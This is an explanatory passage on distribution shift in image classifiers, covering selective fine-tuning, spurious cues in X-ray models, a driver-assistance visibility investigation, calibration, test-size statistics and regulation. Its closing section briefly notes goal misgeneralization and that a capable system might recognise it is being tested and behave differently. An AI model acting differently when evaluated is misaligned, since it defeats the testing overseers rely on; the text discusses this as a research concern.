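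The benefit of freezing layers also depends on the dataset the network was first trained on. Networks transferred between English characters, Kannada characters and another set of handwritten characters did rather poorly with all convolutional layers frozen, but much better when at least one of those layers could change. Old weights can help even when data is plentiful. On the full MNIST training set, weights from other character datasets gave higher accuracy than random ones when all layers could learn.

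### When fine-tuning distorts good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, reported a stronger reason to be careful about retraining all the weights. They took broadly trained networks, trained them further on one dataset, and tested them on similar images and on shifted images that this further training did not include. The table gives accuracy in percent.

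| Weights trained | Similar images, average | Ten shifted sets, average | Sketches → photographs, clip art and paintings | CIFAR-10 → rebuilt CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Last layer first, then all | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ form the feature layer and v is the last layer. The correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and earlier training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1. The last layer is new and starts at v = 0. All the new training examples have x₂ = 0.

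Training only v brings it to 1, and the network is then correct for every input. Training all the weights changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27, but b₂ stays at 1 because no training example involves x₂. The network then fits the training data perfectly but outputs 0.79 instead of 1 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Training the last layer first helps because if v reaches 1 before the other weights are trained, the loss is zero and further training changes nothing.

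The evidence for this explanation in real networks is mixed. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training set by 0.0188 on average, only slightly more than the 0.0167 for shifted images. Training the last layer first reduced both movements to about 0.001, as the theory predicts. Stopping fine-tuning at the best point for the shifted images did not remove the disadvantage.

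Training only the last layer works better than fine-tuning all the weights when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning all the weights gave 71% accuracy on shifted animal photographs, while training only the last layer gave 66%. Training the last layer first and then all the weights takes about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, so it seems a sensible default. It may also protect accuracy on the old images, since these, like the shifted images, are missing from the new training data, but Kumar and colleagues did not test the networks on their original pretraining data.

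### Matching the layer to the shift

Retraining only the last layer works well against spurious cues when the network has already learned the reliable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for large ImageNet networks, and that it matched or beat more complicated methods on standard tests of spurious cues.

Labels can be harder to obtain than computing power. Someone has to identify the spurious cue and find enough examples where it doesn't match the label. In the usual Waterbirds training set, the rarest combination of bird and background has only 56 of 4,795 images. Retraining also works better with images held out from the original training than with reused ones. Le and colleagues' medical tests showed that a network can still rely on spurious cues even when its accuracy on the worst-affected groups improves.

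Other shifts call for changes to other parts of the network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small set of labelled images from the target distribution.

| Shift | Accuracy before (%) | All layers (%) | Best block (%) | Where the best block lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → corrupted copies | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | At the start |
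| Broad classes with new members, such as other vegetables | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | In the middle |
| CIFAR-10 with the labels in reverse order | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | At the end |

If a corruption changes an image x into Ax and A is invertible, a new first layer can undo it, so the later layers can stay as they are. If only the labels change, the features remain useful and only the last layer needs to change. To test this more directly, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network's first block. Retraining that block gave 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.8% for retraining all the layers and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer.

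The choice of which weights to adjust can matter even more without labels. When a test-time adaptation method ran continuously on ImageNet-C, adjusting all the weights lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adjusting only the first block raised it from 46.5% to 49.0%.

When the target examples are labelled, tuning only the best block is often only slightly better than fine-tuning the whole network, and for corrupted images the advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows. Finding the best block requires a separate training run for each block and some held-out target labels. An alternative that needs only one run is to take larger steps in layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. This did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, though usually not as well as tuning the best block. Penalizing weight changes did better than full fine-tuning on three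 of the seven datasets and worse on four, never by more than two points.

These experiments measured accuracy only on the new images. Even with most layers frozen, the network may no longer classify the old images correctly, because retraining the first block changes the input to every later layer. Freezing the other layers makes the update easy to reverse, however. A user can store both versions of the first block and use the old one for old images, if each image's source is recorded.

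## Using image classifiers where errors cause harm

A user who retrains a digit classifier can check a sample of its answers and restore the old weights if accuracy has fallen. In a hospital or a car, the first sign of lost accuracy may be an injury, so developers need to know in advance how often a classifier will be wrong on the images it will be given and which of its answers a person should check.

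### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained CNNs on the NIH and Mount Sinai images and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it.

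| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained only at Mount Sinai or only at NIH each did clearly worse on the other's images. Part of this drop comes from the test images or their labels. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower on NIH images than on Mount Sinai images, but only 0.033 lower than the NIH network did on NIH images. On Mount Sinai images, the NIH network scored 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai network. Neither network's score fell significantly at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to rule out a substantial loss.

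The network trained on both sources had the highest score, 0.931, and seems to have lost the most at Indiana. But much of that 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, and a separate CNN could name the source of more than 99.9% of them. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If a program ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ignores the lungs, its AUC (counting ties as half) is

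0.91 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues found that this rule scored 0.861. When tested on one hospital system at a time, where the rule is useless, the jointly trained network scored 0.805 and 0.733. It did no worse at Indiana, where it scored 0.815, so the test on pooled images had overstated its skill from the start.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 patients from each source and varied only the pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on test images from the sources it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better than before on test images from those sources, but no better on images from Indiana.

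This failure was shown on stored images, and no patient's treatment depended on the classifier's output. The performance of other medical classifiers may fall less. Zech and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the AUC at outside hospitals ranged from 0.889 to 0.983.

### COVID-19 models and the letters on an X-ray

In 2020 several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to see what the models had learned. They combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the models lost half their predictive performance.

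DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models showed as large a drop. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differing definitions of "positive" do not explain it.

They then looked for the cues. X-rays usually carry a letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the letters, and they changed more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. The letters have nothing to do with the disease, so the letter swap is more direct evidence of a spurious cue than the pneumonia study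 offers.

Testing at another hospital does not catch every such cue. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in much the same way in both datasets, so a network could use position and still do well on the outside images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. Their estimate is rough because they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on cues of this kind.

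More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible cue, such as sharpness or contrast. Both cues distinguished positive from negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Other cues may remain in those three datasets. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positives from one of these datasets and their negatives from a different collection in the same region, and their models again did well on their own test images and badly elsewhere.

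### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

The evidence on driving is weaker because it comes from crashes rather than controlled tests. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether that software works. In March 2026 it moved the case to a more detailed stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's own analysis suggests that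 a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, mentions glare, fog and airborne dust. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the questions, and NHTSA extended the deadline for those answers to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

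The suspected defect concerns the warning software at least as much as the network that recognises objects. Distribution shift may not be the cause. Tesla may have trained on plenty of foggy images, and some pictures taken into the sun may contain too little information for any classifier. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance driven in such conditions. The monthly mileage in each driving mode, requested in the July letter, would not separate fog from clear weather.

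### Why confidence scores are not enough

A classifier attaches a probability to each answer, so an obvious safeguard is to accept its confident answers and have a person check the rest. This works best if the classifier is well calibrated. A common measure sorts the n answers into bins by confidence and computes

expected calibration error = Σ (n(b)/n) · |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|, summed over the bins b,

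where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b.

A change in how common a disease is can by itself make a classifier poorly calibrated. Suppose a detector flags 95% of patients with pneumonia and half of those without it. About half of the flagged patients would have pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the rate is 34.2%, but only about 2% would at Indiana, where the rate is 1.0%. When Zech and colleagues compared predicted with observed rates across hospitals, the calibration slope, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4. A hospital that knows its own pneumonia rate can use Bayes' rule to correct for the part of the shift that comes from the change in rate.

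Changes in the images are harder to correct. In a network with no thresholds or normalisation, doubling the contrast of a picture doubles every score. The 7 that scored 6 for "7", 4 for "1" and 0 for the other digits then scores 12, 8 and 0. The softmax raises the probability of "7" from 87% to 98%, although the image contains no new information about the digit.

In *From Benchmark to Deployment* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested how well image classifiers identify the way a fabric is made, for example as twill or jersey, from a photograph. They found that about 29% of the test images were exact copies of training images, which had inflated accuracy from about 86% to 91%. After removing the copies, they tested a modern CNN on 2,928 archive photographs, many of which showed rulers or had unfamiliar framing.

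| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Share that can be accepted at 95% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.0 | 0.158 | 1.6 |
| Stronger data augmentation | 64.0 | 0.087 | 7.4 |
| The same, averaged over three crops | 72.8 | 0.028 | 32.7 |

With standard training, only about 47 of the 2,928 photographs could be accepted automatically if 95% of the accepted answers had to be right. The better method trains on images with more varied scale and framing. In use, it averages the network's probabilities over three crops from the centre of the photograph, which leave out most of the rulers. It needs no labels from the archives. (The paper gives the gain in accuracy as 13.5 points, although the averages in the table differ by 14.8.)

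Accepting answers automatically requires a classifier to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A classifier that gives 58% confidence to every answer and is right 58% of the time has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence cannot be used to choose which answers to accept. Even with the best method, a person would still have to review about two thirds of the archive photographs. Finding the confidence threshold that gives 95% accuracy also requires labelled archive images, because a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs may let through far more errors.

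### Detecting unfamiliar images and asking a person

Another safeguard is a separate detector for inputs unlike the training data. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes methods that compare a new input with the training set, use the relative confidence of the classifier's outputs, or use internal quantities such as gradients.

A classifier can still label an unfamiliar image correctly. A CNN could identify almost every X-ray from a new hospital as unfamiliar, but flagging them all would not show which diagnoses to doubt. Conversely, networks made more errors on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set even though they could hardly distinguish its images from the old ones.

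Rare conditions also produce many false alarms. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving, and a detector flags 95% of foggy images and 5% of clear ones. Then

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16,

so five alarms in six are false. A driver who gets used to ignoring them may ignore the sixth. A stricter detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more fog.

After a correct alarm, something else has to take over. Lohn notes that a car can hand control to its driver, but not to a sleeping passenger if it has no steering wheel. A system might rely on radar or lidar when its cameras fail, though it then depends on fewer sensors. If a car has only cameras, the driver is the only backup. At 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres a second, so a warning just before a crash is of little use. According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions,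 or that they had to intervene.

Referring uncertain cases to a person works better when there is time. In the fabric study, Li and colleagues set a penalty of 1 if the network confuses two fabrics of the same family, 5 if it confuses families such as knits and wovens, and 0.5 for each human check. Accepting every answer gave an average penalty of 0.342 per sample, and checking every sample would have given 0.5. Sending a person only the 21% of samples with the least confident predictions lowered the average to 0.188, 45% less than accepting every answer.

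This saving comes from the ordinary test images, which were also used to choose the threshold, and it assumes that the person is always right. Under shift, the queue for human review may grow quickly, or the network may be confidently wrong and refer too few images. Reaching 95% accuracy on the archive photographs would require staff to check two thirds of them, which would be difficult if they had planned to check a fifth.

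### How many error-free tests it takes

Instead of relying on confidence, a developer can test the classifier on the new kind of image and measure its errors. Suppose the true error rate is p and the test images are independent. The probability of seeing no errors in n images is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn).

A classifier with error rate p has a probability of about e^(−pn) of making no errors on n independent images, which falls to 5% when pn = 3.0. If a classifier makes no errors on 3/p images, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below p. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 images with no errors.

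A single error raises the requirement to about 4.7/p images, or 47,000, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/p. A classifier has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing the error-free test. If its true error rate is just under 1 in 10,000, it will pass a test of 30,000 images only about 5% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it will pass 74% of the time.

All the images must come from the new distribution. If only 300 of 30,000 road images show fog, an error-free test limits the error rate in fog to 1%. The images must also be independent, which neighbouring video frames are not. For m images from each drive, with a correlation ρ between the errors on any two of them, the usual correction is

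effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 30,000 frames come from 100 drives and frames within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent frames is about 970, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.3%. Tumour images from a single slide are also correlated, so their effective number is smaller than their count.

Showing that retraining worked can take far more labels than the retraining itself. Sixteen transcribed lines were enough to improve a handwriting model, but they would be too few to show that its error rate was low. If a test reveals errors and the developer retrains the network on the test images, the next test needs new ones. Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on the original kind of image, so an updated classifier that still has to handle such images needs a second test on them.

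### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in aviation, the car industry and other fields assign safety levels to parts of a system according to the harm a failure could cause. Lohn compared the approximate failure rates for these levels with the error rates of image classifiers. The failure rates in the table come from his comparison. The other columns assume that the classifier processes ten images per second, that every wrong answer is a failure, and that the 3/p rule applies to hours of use.

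| Safety level | Failures allowed per hour | Errors allowed per image | Error-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation D (lowest with a set rate) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 36 million | 3,000 |
| Automotive A (lowest) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 36 billion | 3 million |
| Automotive D (highest) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 3.6 trillion | 300 million |
| Aviation A (highest) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 36 trillion | 3 billion |

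The best ImageNet classifiers in 2020 got 11 to 15% of their first answers wrong. For systems used occasionally, one general standard limits failures per use instead of per hour, and its lowest level allows about one failure in ten uses. Lohn places image classifiers at that level, although an error rate above 10% strictly fails to meet it. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold would still leave about 1 error in 1,000 answers, thousands of times too many for the lowest aviation level in the table. Lohn concludes that reliability is a more immediate problem for AI than testing, since these error rates come from images like those in the training set.

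The comparison is harsh in some ways. Lohn says that treating safety levels as failure rates does the standards a disservice, and some standards reject failure probabilities for software altogether. One misclassified frame rarely causes a crash, because a car's camera captures the same object in many frames. Engineers can also build a reliable system from less reliable parts. For example, two classifiers that each misclassify 1% of images will both be wrong on only 1 in 10,000 images if their errors are independent.

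Distribution shift can make the errors of two classifiers less independent. If fog causes all the errors of both, they will be wrong on the same 1% of images, and the second will catch none of the first one's mistakes. Pairing a camera with radar works better than pairing it with another camera, because radar and a camera are less likely to fail for the same reason.

The required level also depends on whether a person can step in. For a common situation with life-threatening consequences, the automotive standard assigns level B if the driver can easily control the failure and level D if control is difficult or impossible. Level D allows one tenth of the failure rate that level B does. If drivers do not know that the cameras are blinded, it is wrong to assign level B on the assumption that they can easily control the failure.

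Lohn proposes a further kind of safety level for unfamiliar inputs, which would set an acceptable failure rate for each degree of departure from the training data. The overall error rate is then

overall error = Σ f(k) · e(k), summed over the degrees k,

where f(k) is how often inputs of degree k occur and e(k) is the error rate on them. Suppose 99% of images are ordinary, with an error rate of 0.01%, 0.9% are somewhat unusual, with 1%, and 0.1% are very unusual, with 30%. The overall error is 0.049%, and about three fifths of it comes from the rarest group. Further work on ordinary images could remove at most a fifth of the errors.

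Estimating e(k) is easier than the word "brittle" suggests. Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways and at ten strengths, and tested five CNNs on them. In most cases accuracy declined gradually as the alterations became stronger, so tests at a few strengths can indicate accuracy at the strengths in between, but not under an untested kind of alteration. The frequencies f(k) may be harder to obtain, particularly for conditions that have not occurred yet.

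### What regulators ask for

In the US, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates when it suspects a defect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device normally needs another review.

Retraining a classifier for each new hospital or scanner would be slow if every change needed a new FDA application, so US law allows a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance and keep test data separate from training data. In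 draft guidance from January 2025, it also recommends plans for monitoring performance after sale, since patients and equipment can change.

Planned retraining on images from a new scanner fits this scheme well. Test-time adaptation fits it less easily because it changes the classifier with every batch, so no one can test each version before use.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Training and test data must account for the setting where the system will be used, so an X-ray classifier tested only at the hospital that supplied its training images would be hard to defend for use elsewhere. The Act also requires monitoring after sale and human oversight, and it warns that people tend to rely too much on automated answers.

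The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cars come under separate approval rules, and most of the Act's duties do not apply to them directly.

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act sets a general maximum error rate for image classifiers, so someone has to choose that rate, p, before using the 3/p rule to calculate the number of tests. The choice depends on how much harm an error can do and how well the alternatives, including people, perform.

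### From image classifiers to AI safety

Researchers in AI safety have used results like these for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists robustness to distributional shift as one of five practical research problems. It gives the example of a cleaning robot that learns habits in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor. The main concern is that a system will perform badly in a new setting but still report high confidence, so nobody intervenes.

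Image classifiers provide good evidence that this can happen. The COVID-19 models scored well on their own test images while relying on letters at the edge of the picture, and the fabric network was inaccurate and poorly calibrated on archive photographs. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later reported the same pattern in a system that acts. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored it. As with the coloured digits, the training data fit both the intended rule and a simpler one.

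Such examples show that a failure is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often it will happen in a much larger system. Lohn's results are evidence against the view that neural networks collapse as soon as conditions change. He also compares published error rates for people and for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. The program made fewer errors than people on most recordings of clearly read text, but more on accented or noisy speech. In real noise it got 21.6% of words wrong, compared with 11.8% for people, which is a large difference but far from a collapse.

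Today's general-purpose systems were trained on far more varied data than any classifier in these cases, which probably makes large drops in accuracy on ordinary photographs less common. The size of a small CNN's drop is therefore a poor predictor of theirs. But broad training does not guarantee accuracy on specialised images. In the fabric study, CLIP classified only 13.5% of images correctly without further training, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 14 classes. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may do much better.

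The statistical argument applies to general assistants more directly than the accuracy figures do, because the 3/p rule holds for any kind of system. But the rule requires independent tests drawn from the conditions of use, and these are harder to define for a general assistant than for an X-ray classifier, because people may ask an assistant almost anything and one task can involve hundreds of dependent steps. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A network that can identify which hospital an X-ray came from is a very simple example of distinguishing sources, but we can't infer from it how often a general system would act on such a difference.
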